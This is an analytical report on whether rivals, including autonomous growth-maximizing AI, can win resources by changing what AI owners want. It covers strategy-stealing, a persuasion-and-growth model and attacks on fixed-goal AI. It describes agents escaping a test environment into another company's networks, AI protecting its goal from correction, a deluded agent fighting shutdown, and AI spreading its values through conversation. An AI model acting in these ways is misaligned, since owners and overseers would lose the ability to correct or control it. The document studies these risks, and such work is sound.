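# Manipulating the owners of AI: can rivals win by changing what humans want?

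## Owners, their AI systems and the strategy-stealing assumption

Companies, governments and individuals increasingly let AI systems trade, negotiate, write software and manage money for them. Much AI safety research is about whether such a system will do what its owner wants. Even if it does, outsiders can change what the owner wants, through argument, flattery, propaganda or slowly growing dependence. An obedient AI then carries out the owner's new wishes as faithfully as the old ones. A competitor could gain control of resources this way without building a better AI or producing anything more cheaply.

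The problem would be worse if the competitor's own goals could not be manipulated. Researchers have described rivals that want only to grow and whose aim stays the same whatever anyone tells them. Such a rival might be able to persuade others while being immune to persuasion itself. That depends on whose wishes each AI serves and who can change them.

### A pension fund and its rival

Suppose a pension fund invests the savings of 200,000 teachers. Its trustees want to pay pensions for decades, and they have handed the investing to an AI system. An investment firm uses an equally capable AI system, and the firm's owner wants the firm to be as large as possible. Both systems do what their owners ask.

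An AI system's principal is the person or group whose wishes it exists to serve. The trustees are the principal of the fund's AI, and the firm's owner is the principal of the firm's AI. Neither AI owns anything. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* explains that an AI agent has no legal personhood, can't be sued in its own name, and holds no title to assets. The teachers' money belongs to the fund, and the trustees decide where it goes.

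Paul Christiano, an early developer of methods for training AI from human feedback, gave a widely used definition of this kind of obedience in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In Filan (2021), an interview, he called this property intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. Christiano counts an AI as aligned even if it goes to the shop for apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Better knowledge of H would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

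Christiano chose this reading deliberately. The fund's AI has the task of doing "whatever the trustees want", which is a goal by reference because it changes when their wants change. If a rival talks the trustees into a foolish investment, the AI that makes it has no defect under Christiano's definition. He admitted that the definition was very imprecise, and thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying". Designers can instead write a fixed goal into a system so that nobody's later change of mind alters it.

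The firm's owner, as described, is a growth maximizer, an actor whose only aim is to increase its own resources or its share of them. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed an extreme version, which he called "locust-like" value systems. An AI that wants to make paperclips, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, gathers resources to make them, while Carlsmith's locusts only want to expand and consume. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, a trade that even the paperclip maker would refuse. The paperclip maker would also agree to a truce in a wasteful race, since waste would leave it with fewer paperclips, but locusts have no reason to agree because they like the race. Carlsmith left open how realistic such values are.

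This report calls the other side a human-centered coalition, meaning people and institutions that pool AI and other resources to serve human interests. The teachers' fund could belong to one, together with other funds, a few governments and the companies that supply their AI. The coalition's members don't need to work faster or think better than machines. Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a guard for the children, the parent supplies the values and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems serve them.

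The researcher Tom Davidson reached a similar view using ordinary economics in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but owners of capital still receive income from it, and AI can invest that income for them. Davidson saw no competitive pressure that would make AI systems the owners, because an investor can compete by letting an AI earn as much as possible without supervision. His argument assumes that the AI is aligned. He expected wealth to become heavily concentrated among a small fraction of humans.

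### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had stated the general claim behind such optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers do not share) uses to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the rest. If the assumption holds, humans will keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future, as one would hope. Christiano borrowed the name from game theory, where a player in certain symmetric games can adopt any winning strategy an opponent might have.

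The influence has to be flexible, meaning resources and power whose final use people can decide later, because humans do not yet know everything they will want. An unaligned AI with a definite goal does not have this uncertainty. The assumption therefore requires that humans can turn a good plan for filling the world with paperclips into a good plan for gathering land, money and computing power that they can later use as they please.

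Adapting the firm's strategy looks easy for the pension fund. If the firm's AI works out that land beside power lines will become valuable once data centres need it, the fund's AI can buy such land too. The trustees do not have to understand the plan, because their AI can search for it by the same methods. But the fund eventually pays pensions while the firm reinvests, so it will grow more slowly than the firm even if both invest equally well and the firm persuades no one. A growing share of wealth for the firm is therefore not by itself evidence that it has manipulated anyone.

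Christiano relied on a result by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a total of 1. The shares may depend on a fact about the world, X, that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares in the same way, so that no player has a built-in advantage. Taylor divided the players into coalitions and asked how large a share a large coalition can guarantee itself, whatever X turns out to be.

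Her main theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If it knows the policies of the other players, it has a policy of its own that secures an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. The proof is short enough to follow with Christiano's numbers:

1. Let there be 1,000 players, 990 of them human and 10 of them unaligned AI systems that act together. Here k is 100.
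2. The humans split into 99 groups of 10. Each group copies the AI systems' policy, including any random choices in it, and makes those choices independently of the other groups.
3. There are now 100 groups of equal size with the same policy. Since the game is symmetric, all of them have the same expected share.
4. The shares sum to 1, so each group expects 1/100. The AI systems get that much and the humans get the other 99/100.

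The humans need very little coordination for this. Members of a group of ten must act together, as the ten AI systems do, but the 99 groups need not consult one another. Taylor had also proved that in some games a majority can take nearly everything by secretly agreeing on an action that outsiders are unlikely to guess. The copying policy needs no such secret. Taylor pointed out that this is useful because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes a majority's secret hard to keep.

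A commenter objected that the theorem might establish less than it seems to, and the reply under Taylor's post conceded that it guarantees only a share in proportion to size. The guaranteed share also rises in steps, so a coalition with exactly two thirds of the players can secure two thirds of the total, but one just short of that is guaranteed only half. The commenter reported games in which such a coalition cannot get more than half.

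Copying the minority's strategy is a larger difficulty. The majority must know what the minority is doing, and in practice the right way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. A fund that owns no harbour cannot copy a rival's plan for using one. Taylor suggested treating an "action" as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but said it was not obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour in that form, and left the problem open.

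Two features of the model limit what it can show about persuasion. The total is fixed, so no player can destroy part of it or threaten to, and every player stays in the same coalition throughout. No move in the game can make a human player support the other side, or make 50 of the 990 humans hand over their shares because they have come to want something else. Taylor's proof therefore gives no assurance against a rival who wins by changing minds. Christiano offered the assumption only as a rough approximation and listed eleven ways it could fail, two of which concern persuasion.

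### Three kinds of rival

The fund's ability to answer persuasion with persuasion depends on who or what is behind the rival AI. "Growth maximizer" covers at least three cases, which differ a good deal in this respect.

The investment firm's owner is a human who currently wants growth. The firm's AI pursues growth because the owner does, so its goal is a goal by reference, like that of the fund's AI. The owner might take up philanthropy, lose interest, or leave the firm to a daughter who wants to run an orchestra. The trustees and the owner can each try to persuade the other. One side may be more skilled or less scrupulous, but both can be influenced.

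An institution's charter or incentives can also commit it to growth, even if nobody in it values growth for its own sake. A firm might have no single owner, a charter that names growth as its purpose, and a board that dismisses any chief executive who misses the target. Converting the chief executive to other values would achieve little, because the board would appoint a new one. Rivals could still try to persuade people to amend the charter or lawmakers to change the incentives, but that would be slower and more expensive than manipulating a single owner. The pension fund's rules may likewise keep its trustees from acting on a sudden enthusiasm.

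The hardest case is an autonomous system whose goal nobody can change. Such a system has no owner and its goal is fixed, two properties that are easy to confuse. Recent writing has paid most attention to the missing owner. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a law article by Seán Boddy and co-authors on AI agents that cause harm for which no one can find a responsible principal. The principal may be hidden or, more worryingly according to the article, may not exist. These situations are different for the pension fund, because someone could still change a hidden principal's mind if they could work out who the principal is.

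Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) defined the ownerless case more exactly in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that obtains and allocates the resources it needs to keep running, and plans and acts without ongoing human involvement. They thought such agents were possible in the near term, but in April 2026 they found limited evidence that any AI agent could support itself economically for long in realistic conditions.

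Events have since brought the possibility closer. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay from later in 2026, discusses an incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and reached the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. The essay calls those agents rogue but not sovereign, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers, which someone could have switched off as a last resort. Its author thinks today's best systems may already have the abilities that self-sovereignty requires, and reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release such agents deliberately.

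None of this shows that an ownerless system would have a fixed goal. Qu and colleagues' definition includes the ability to revise one's own behaviour and strategies, and it does not require a constant goal. A rival could use persuasion without being vulnerable to it only if the rival had no owner and its goal could not be changed. The incident at OpenAI does not fully establish either property.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

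The ways of changing an owner's mind also need separate names. The definitions here follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who wrote them to prepare for experiments on people.

Persuasion, the broadest term, covers any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The other person has room to reflect and changes their mind only if they find the case convincing after examining it. The investment firm uses rational persuasion if it sends the trustees its audited results and explains why it wants their business.

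Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The manipulator may exploit a known bias or misrepresent information. For example, a firm manipulates the trustees if it invents a deadline so that they have no time to think. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, for instance with forged accounts.

Coercion, by contrast, forcibly restricts a person's choices, as when the firm threatens to ruin the fund unless the trustees sign. The trustees' beliefs may not change. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish nudging, which changes how options appear, for example by making one the default on a form.

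These definitions sort influence by its method. For the same reason, the DeepMind team distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It harms the outcome only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. The team left aside whether rational persuasion can do harm too. In the fund's case it could, since the trustees could hand over the teachers' savings after hearing an honest argument that happened to be wrong. The word "deliberately" narrows the definition of manipulation further. If the trustees came to rely so heavily on an adviser's AI that they stopped forming their own views, and nobody had planned this, they would have lost much of their independence without being manipulated.

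## The argument that human owners can be attacked through their minds

Christiano described two persuasion failures. In "persuasion as fragility", a rival changes the mind of the person an AI serves. In "asymmetric persuasion", some values are easier to spread than others, and the people who hold them gain influence by recruiting. Either can happen without the other, and they require different defences.

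### Persuasion as fragility

Paul Christiano imagined an AI whose goal is "whatever Paul wants". A rival could disrupt it by killing Paul, but changing what Paul wants would be enough, because the AI would then pursue the new aim with all its ability. Paul's mind is therefore part of the AI's attack surface, the set of points where an adversary can act on a system to change what it does. The pension fund's attack surface likewise includes its trustees and any consultants, colleagues and relatives whose opinions the trustees take seriously.

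Christiano compared this with a physical weakness. An AI that does whatever Paul wants needs Paul alive, because nobody else can settle what the goal is. A rival could therefore gain leverage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. A paperclip maximizer has no such person to protect, but machines rely on complicated infrastructure, and Christiano allowed that this might be the bigger liability.

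He thought that owners could, at least in principle, defend themselves against persuasion more easily than against plagues, because they could talk to others only in tightly controlled settings. But few people would willingly avoid all other people, though most would avoid a plague. Trustees who refused all outside contact would also be slow to learn that a company they had invested in was failing.

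Two years later, Christiano's *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition* (2021) looked for a less demanding arrangement. It imagines two people, Alice and Bob, whose AI systems make money and fight wars for them while they work out what they want at their own pace. If the AI systems protect them well enough, their conclusions should not depend on who is winning the competition. Conversation is the weak point in this plan. Alice needs Bob's knowledge and objections to think well, and the two have disagreements to settle, but every conversation gives Bob a chance to leave out facts or play on Alice's fears. They could think separately for a long time, but one of them might come back with hostile intentions that the other could not detect.

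Christiano wrote that he did not think intent alignment addressed this problem and was not sure it had a clean answer. He also saw a drawback in protecting people from competition too thoroughly. A group that reasons badly tends to lose ground to groups that reason better, which puts some limit on its mistakes. If its AI systems guarantee its resources whatever it believes, the group can stay wrong indefinitely. Even perfect isolation would therefore leave the trustees exposed to their own bad ideas.

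### Asymmetric persuasion

Asymmetric persuasion doesn't require AI. Christiano imagined a world in which people are easier to win over to a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than to a complicated and subtle set of values. Supporters of the simple ideology can then use persuasion as a strategy that supporters of the subtle values can't copy, because the same effort brings them fewer converts.

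Most of the strategies in the pension fund example do not have this problem. Land beside a power line is worth the same to the fund as to the investment firm. But a slogan's usefulness depends on what its owner believes. "Make the fund as big as possible" is short enough to be a slogan. The trustees actually want to balance the claims of teachers who retire next year against those of teachers who retire in forty years, at a level of risk that both groups can accept. Any short version of that aim leaves out most of what matters.

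Christiano considered this a more important problem than fragility because it matters before powerful AI systems exist. Fragility becomes serious once AI systems hold a large part of the world's resources on their owners' behalf, while ideologies have been competing for followers for much longer. He compared the problem to the way values drift between generations, which he called the most obvious way strategy-stealing had failed in the past. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make his descendants share them, however much land he left them.

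That kind of drift did not worry Christiano much. His own values came from many generations that had each given way to the next, and he thought later people might be wiser. He also had mixed feelings about asymmetric persuasion, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons and he approved of some kinds of argument. But he expected the comparison with ordinary cultural change to weaken as technology advanced. If a brute-force search found an argument that convinced someone to maximize complexity, he would not conclude that doing so was probably fine. Such a search selects messages for their effect on the listener, so a true message has an advantage only if its truth makes it more effective. Christiano credited the computer engineer Wei Dai with emphasizing this failure.

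In *Partial Value Takeover Without World Takeover*, the researcher Katja Grace described how an AI might gain influence by changing what humans want. An AI that wanted red vertical stripes near the letter X, for example, could design a flag with that pattern for a cause likely to become popular, or invent slang that people might pick up. An AI that talks to billions of people every day could also spread its values by taking them for granted in conversation. Grace argued that an AI that is more eloquent than most people, but unable to take over the world, would usually do better this way than by hiding its aims and waiting. A 1% share of influence might be worth about 1% of the future, and the AI would not have to risk everything on a complete takeover.

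If Grace is right, people should expect powerful attempts to change human values before they face AI systems capable of seizing control. Those attempts would be easier to see than a hidden plot. She also thought the outcome could be harmless, since people who enjoy communicating would lose little if their symbols gained some stripes. One reader replied that an AI might want people to spend all their time making stripes. A growth maximizer is closer to the reader's case than to Grace's, because no amount of resources satisfies it.

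### Why better AI design would not remove the problem

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, responded to Christiano's list with a comment that sorted nine of the eleven failures into three types:

- **Some goals make influence easier to gather.** Developers may find it easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around.
- **The contest is not unit-sum.** Some actors can threaten to destroy value, or leave others to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as avoiding extinction.
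- **People want more than influence.** They want to stay alive, to stay in touch with the world without going insane, and to have many other things besides.

Both persuasion failures fall under both the first and third types. Fragility belongs with the goals that make influence harder to gather because some values need a living person to decide eventually what the resources are for. A designer could reduce that weakness by specifying more of the goal in advance. Asymmetric persuasion belongs there only while humans remain an important part of the contest. If machines made all the decisions without consulting anyone, having values that are easy to argue for would bring little advantage.

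But people also want to keep talking to one another, and a better-designed AI does not change that. A human-centered coalition must either accept some exposure to persuasion or give up contact its members value. A growth maximizer doesn't face this choice, since it values contact only as a means to growth. Carlsmith treats persuasion as one possible failure among several, alongside the need to protect frail human bodies and the reluctance of decent people to lie or steal.

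### A model of persuasion and growth

In a reply under his post, Christiano said the list of failures should probably include people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This concerned him more than people dropping out of the competition, and with good reason, since resources that change sides also strengthen the rival.

A small model shows how such transfers compare with ordinary economic growth. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented rates. Let m be the share of all resources that growth maximizers control, so that the human side has 1 − m. Three yearly rates determine what happens to m:

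1. Maximizers convert people on the human side at rate a. Their persuasive effort is proportional to their share, so the human side loses a fraction am of its resources each year. As a part of all resources, that is am(1 − m).
2. The human side converts maximizers at rate b in the same way and wins back bm(1 − m).
3. The maximizers' resources grow faster than the human side's by g a year. Growth alone therefore raises their share by gm(1 − m).

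Adding the gains and subtracting the loss gives

dm/dt = (a − b + g)m(1 − m).

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources and maximizers control 10 of them. If a is 0.20 and the other two rates are zero, about 2 units pass to the maximizers in the first year. When each side has 500 units, the rate is 50 units a year. Transfers then slow down because fewer people are left to convert.

The share depends on the three rates only through a − b + g, so a persuasion advantage of 0.05 a year has the same effect as a growth advantage of 0.05 a year. The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* has an example of pure growth, in which two investors start with $50 each and one triples its money every year while the other doubles it. After ten years the faster investor has 98% of the total. In the model this is a g of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 3/2. A rival with the same returns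 as everyone else would also go from 50% to 98% in ten years if it converted people at 0.41 a year and lost none of its own supporters.

The time to reach any given share follows from the ratio of the two sides, m/(1 − m), which grows exponentially at the combined rate, a − b + g. Going from a 1% share to 50% raises the ratio from 1/99 to 1. This 99-fold increase takes ln 99/(a − b + g), or about 4.6/(a − b + g).

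| Combined rate (a − b + g) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 0.10 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 23 | 34 |

If a equals b and g is zero, the shares stay where they are, even if many people change sides every year. Evidence that people are easy to persuade is therefore not enough to show that the human side will lose, because the outcome also depends on how easily it can win converts back. In persuasion as fragility, b is zero because the rival has no one to convert, so any positive a lets the rival gain. In asymmetric persuasion, both sides can win converts, but a is larger than b.

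The model doesn't establish whether *b* is zero for any real rival. Persuasion experiments don't directly measure *a* either, because they mostly measure how opinions change after a conversation, not how many resources move from one side to the other each year.

### When a defence is worth its cost

Protective measures usually cost money. If the trustees have an independent team check every outside proposal, they pay the team and sometimes miss a good investment while they wait. Suppose a defence lowers a but also lowers the human side's growth rate. Since g is the gap between the two sides' growth rates, it rises by as much as the human side's growth rate falls. The combined rate therefore falls only if a falls by more than the growth rate does. If a falls by less, the defence speeds up the loss.

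For example, let a be 0.05 and the other rates zero, so that maximizers need 92 years to go from 1% to half. Checking outside proposals might reduce a to 0.02 but slow the human side's growth by 0.01 a year. The combined rate is then 0.03, and the maximizers need 153 years. Cutting off all outside contact might reduce a to zero but slow the human side's growth by 0.08 a year through lost trade and information. The maximizers would then reach half in 57 years without converting anyone. Christiano objected that people would hate isolation, but it can also weaken their position against the maximizers.

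Isolation has a further disadvantage against a rival with human supporters, because people who do not talk to outsiders cannot convert them. Isolation then helps only if it reduces a by more than the lost growth and the reduction in b combined. It is more attractive against a rival with a truly fixed goal, because such a rival could not be converted anyway.

Even a defence that passes the test may only slow the rise in the maximizers' share. To stop it, the human side has to bring the combined rate down to zero, for instance by matching its rival's growth and winning back as many people as it loses. Slowing the rise may still be worthwhile if the coalition has another plan for the extra decades.

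### What the model leaves out

Some people will never convert, and if they own 30% of all resources and neither side grows faster, persuasion can take the maximizers to 70% at most. A growth advantage has no such limit, because even the most stubborn owners' share of the total shrinks as long as a rival keeps growing faster. Over long periods, growth may therefore be more dangerous than persuasion, although the basic model treats them as equivalent.

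The model also ties a rival's persuasive effort to its share of resources. Grace's example of an AI that talks to billions of people suggests that this could be badly wrong. Suppose a rival converts 5% of the human side's remaining resources every year, regardless of its own share. Its share would grow from 1% to 50% in under 14 years, compared with 92 years in the basic model at a rate of 0.05. A small company with an AI that much of the population uses might be closer to this case.

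Rates can also change, because persuaders improve and people learn to recognize a trick after seeing it a few times. A burst of persuasion at 0.50 a year that stopped working after three years would raise a rival's share from 1% to only 4.3%. The long-run danger depends on whether new methods of persuasion appear faster than people learn to resist the old ones, which can't be determined from the model.

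Converts may also change their minds again without any help from the human side. At a combined rate of 0.20, the maximizers' share levels off at 75% if 0.05 of their holdings return this way each year. If more than 0.20 return each year, their share declines towards zero.

How much the future could lose to bad ideas depends heavily on whether people eventually recover from them, and Christiano and Dai disagreed about how often they do. Dai guessed that the world could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value because people reason badly, or because someone talks them into bad ideas that they then ask their AI systems to lock in. He had watched several people close to him become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. One of them, whom he had considered sensible enough to trust with a great deal of his money, now feared for his life because he was going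 to get a Covid vaccine. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 10% from errors that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He saw little evidence that such declines in reasoning become permanent. Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence of permanence, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future.

Owners who have been manipulated may not get the chance to correct their mistake if they have made a commitment they can't undo. Christiano thought that most of his first 10% came from people's ability to lock in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. A pension fund trustee who becomes enthusiastic about the rival firm can recover next year, but if the trustees have meanwhile signed a contract that permanently transfers the teachers' savings, recovering won't bring the money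 back.

### Stopping a rival without copying it

The model also limits each side to growing and persuading. Christiano pointed out that a large human coalition can also use its majority to stop a minority from doing something harmful. If the investment firm's AI wins clients by manipulating them, the coalition can ban the practice or take away the firm's licence instead of building an equally manipulative AI. Christiano also suggested that a majority might tax savers to recover some of the advantage that an actor gains by caring only about the long-term future.

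This is a strong reply while the rival is small. A coalition with 99% of the world's resources can usually enforce a rule against a rival with 1%. It doesn't need slogans as catchy as the rival's, or a human owner on the other side whom it could convert. Even at a combined rate of 0.20, the coalition has about 12 years before the rival reaches 10%.

However, the majority has to agree that it faces a threat, and a persuasive rival can undermine that agreement without converting half the world. In many legislatures a few well-placed members can delay a bill for years, and a public that likes the firm's product may not want a ban. Asymmetric persuasion could also win a simple ideology enough followers to form a majority, and they would then have the power to forbid things too.

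Carlsmith thought that the best futures would probably require a lot of constraint on locust-like competitors, including rules against creating them. But he found the prospect frightening, and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Authorities with that much control could become tyrannical, or could block harmless growth and experimentation. They would also be an obvious target for persuasion, since a rival that won over the few people in charge could turn the rules against everyone else.

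## What can still be attacked in a system with a fixed goal

Suppose the investment firm no longer has an owner, and its AI keeps running the business with one written goal, to make the firm's resources as large as possible. The human side would have nobody to convert, so b, the rate at which it wins back resources in the model of persuasion and growth, would be zero. This holds only if nobody can change the AI's goal, and even then people might be able to defeat the AI in some other way.

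### Why a system would protect its goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro called the tendency to protect this function a drive, meaning that it is present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

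*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why an AI would usually keep its goal, using the example of one that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard the old goal nearly always wins. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it used to want, so it has good reason to guard beforehand against suggestions that would change its goal.

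Appeals to other values would fail for the same reason. Miller and colleagues imagined a person pleading with a paperclip maximizer that is about to turn them into paperclips. If the AI had made a mathematical error, the person could point it out. Otherwise they would have to show that sparing them would eventually lead to more paperclips. The trustees could convince the firm's AI that teachers deserve a secure old age, and it would still make the same trades.

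However, whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that act to raise a score computed by a program called a reward function. In its toy example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past its user, who corrects the program. One type of agent foresees that it would act on the corrected program, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Another type plans as if its current program would always govern its actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Its program is corrected, and it collects diamonds.

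Designers can build capable agents that don't defend their goals, though someone who deliberately released a growth maximizer would presumably prefer one that does. Whether existing AI systems defend their goals is an empirical question.

A written goal is also stored on a computer, where it can be changed without persuading anyone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) uses the term "goal co-option" for attacks by an opponent who controls the system an agent runs on and can therefore rewrite its reward function. If the firm's AI rents its computers, their owner may be able to do this. The rest of this section assumes that the AI has secured its code.

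### False evidence

The goal only determines which outcomes the AI prefers, and the AI also needs beliefs about the world to choose actions. The firm's AI buys land where it expects data centres, so a competitor who plants forged planning applications can make it buy worthless fields. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives an extreme case, in which an agent mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

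Financial markets already have versions of this attack. Manheim described traders who illegally post orders they intend to cancel, which lures others into buying or selling. Traders can also make real transactions privately, so that competitors learn from a distorted sample. Hiding evidence is useful when fake evidence would be impossible to create or easy to detect.

A persuader may be able to change the AI's conclusions without controlling the evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses persuaders who propose a new way to interpret data their audience already has. A competitor could publish an analysis that credits the firm's past profits to low interest rates instead of good choices of land. If the AI accepted this explanation, it might abandon a strategy that works.

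Manheim thought that simple agents with simple reward functions were easier to exploit. The firm's AI has a simple goal, which helps a competitor predict how it will respond to a piece of news. But the AI may be very sophisticated, and it has a strong incentive to check its sources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expected such systems to try to detect deception and defend themselves against manipulation.

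Bad investments also produce losses, which should eventually reveal the mistake. But *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia) notes that, although mathematical results suggest rational agents who share evidence should eventually agree, the same evidence can drive them further apart if their background assumptions differ. A competitor who had influenced how the AI interprets its losses could therefore mislead it for much longer than one who had planted a few false documents.

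### A corrupted measure of growth

The firm's AI can't observe growth directly. It has to rely on bank balances, valuations and other records, and it may be able to change them itself.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The paper considers four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Three of them, which seek reward, correct predictions, or a goal defined by their observations, would use the box to feed themselves convenient inputs. The fourth, which seeks knowledge, would not rely on the box, because invented inputs would teach it nothing about the outside world.

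They calculated when the reward-seeker would choose to use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects without using it.

1. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists.
2. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). This generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box.
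3. The first amount exceeds the second when P is greater than 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects half the maximum reward will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 90% of the maximum may not use it until it is 91% sure. A competitor might exploit this by offering a struggling maximizer an accounting system that reports whatever balance the maximizer enters.

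Whether the firm's AI would accept depends on how its designers wrote the goal. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot told to maximize the number in its register of wins can increase that number without winning any games. A robot whose goal is to win actual games has no reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues described several designs that remove the incentive to tamper, under stated assumptions. One calculates reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from its sensors. A careful designer could therefore remove this weakness in principle, but false records could still fool the AI.

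Even a deluded maximizer could be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward-seeker with a delusion box then has the same best strategy as an agent that only wants to survive, because it receives the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The firm's AI might stop competing for land but still fight anyone who tried to switch it off.

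### A goal that loses its meaning

Designers have to write a goal in terms of some model of the world, and a capable agent will improve its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the old goal no longer determines which states it should prefer.

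De Blanc tested a repair on a much simpler case. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His program searched for the translation between the old and new models that best predicted what would happen in each from the other. The best result from ten runs put all the value on the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But de Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it worked only for a certain class of models and needed too much computation for large ones.

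Like temperature, "the firm's resources" depends on definitions, though it may seem clearer. After a merger, the AI would need to decide whether the combined company counts as the firm. It would face a similar question about copies of itself that run under another company's control. A competitor might propose a deal that exploits this uncertainty.

A new model can also reverse an agent's behaviour by accident. Everitt and colleagues gave the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still reads the numbers in the old order, it will encourage the opposite behaviour, though neither the goal nor the world has changed. An outsider would find it hard to cause such an error deliberately, and even harder to control what the agent did next, so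 the error is probably more of a danger to the maximizer than a useful means of attack for its rivals.

### Huge payoffs at tiny probabilities

An agent can also be too willing to gamble. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal refuses at first, because the more money the man offers, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

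The trick works because Pascal sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so the mugger can raise the offer until it outweighs any fixed level of doubt. A system designed to maximize its resources has the same weakness. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a similar argument from plausible facts about the long-term future, which means the mugger may not need magic. For example, a stranger could ask the firm's AI to fund research with a one-in-a-trillion chance of providing access to another galaxy.

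A maximizer that cares about its share of all resources is harder to exploit, because no share can exceed 100%, so a stranger can't make up for growing doubt by promising more. Suppose the maximizer has 10% and a stranger asks for a tenth of that, or 1% of the total. Even if the stranger promises it everything in return, agreeing makes sense only if the chance of success is above about 1.1%. If the stranger asks for only a millionth of the total, the chance must still be above about 1 in 900,000.

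This argument can use threats instead of rewards. Miller and colleagues imagined someone who claims to control an infinite universe and threatens a paperclip maximizer with the destruction of paperclips everywhere unless it pays. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the claim is true could be enough to make it pay. The maximizer could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this policy does not cover Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward.

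### Errors in building successors

A system that stays the same will eventually fall behind, so the firm's AI has reason to build a better version of itself. Like its own designers, it must then find a way to make a capable system pursue a particular goal. If it trains its successor on records from years when land was profitable, the successor might learn to acquire land for its own sake. Omohundro warned that even a subtle change of goal could make a system behave very badly, by its earlier standards, for its entire future. He expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes, and to trust their own commitment to the goal more than their copies' commitment.

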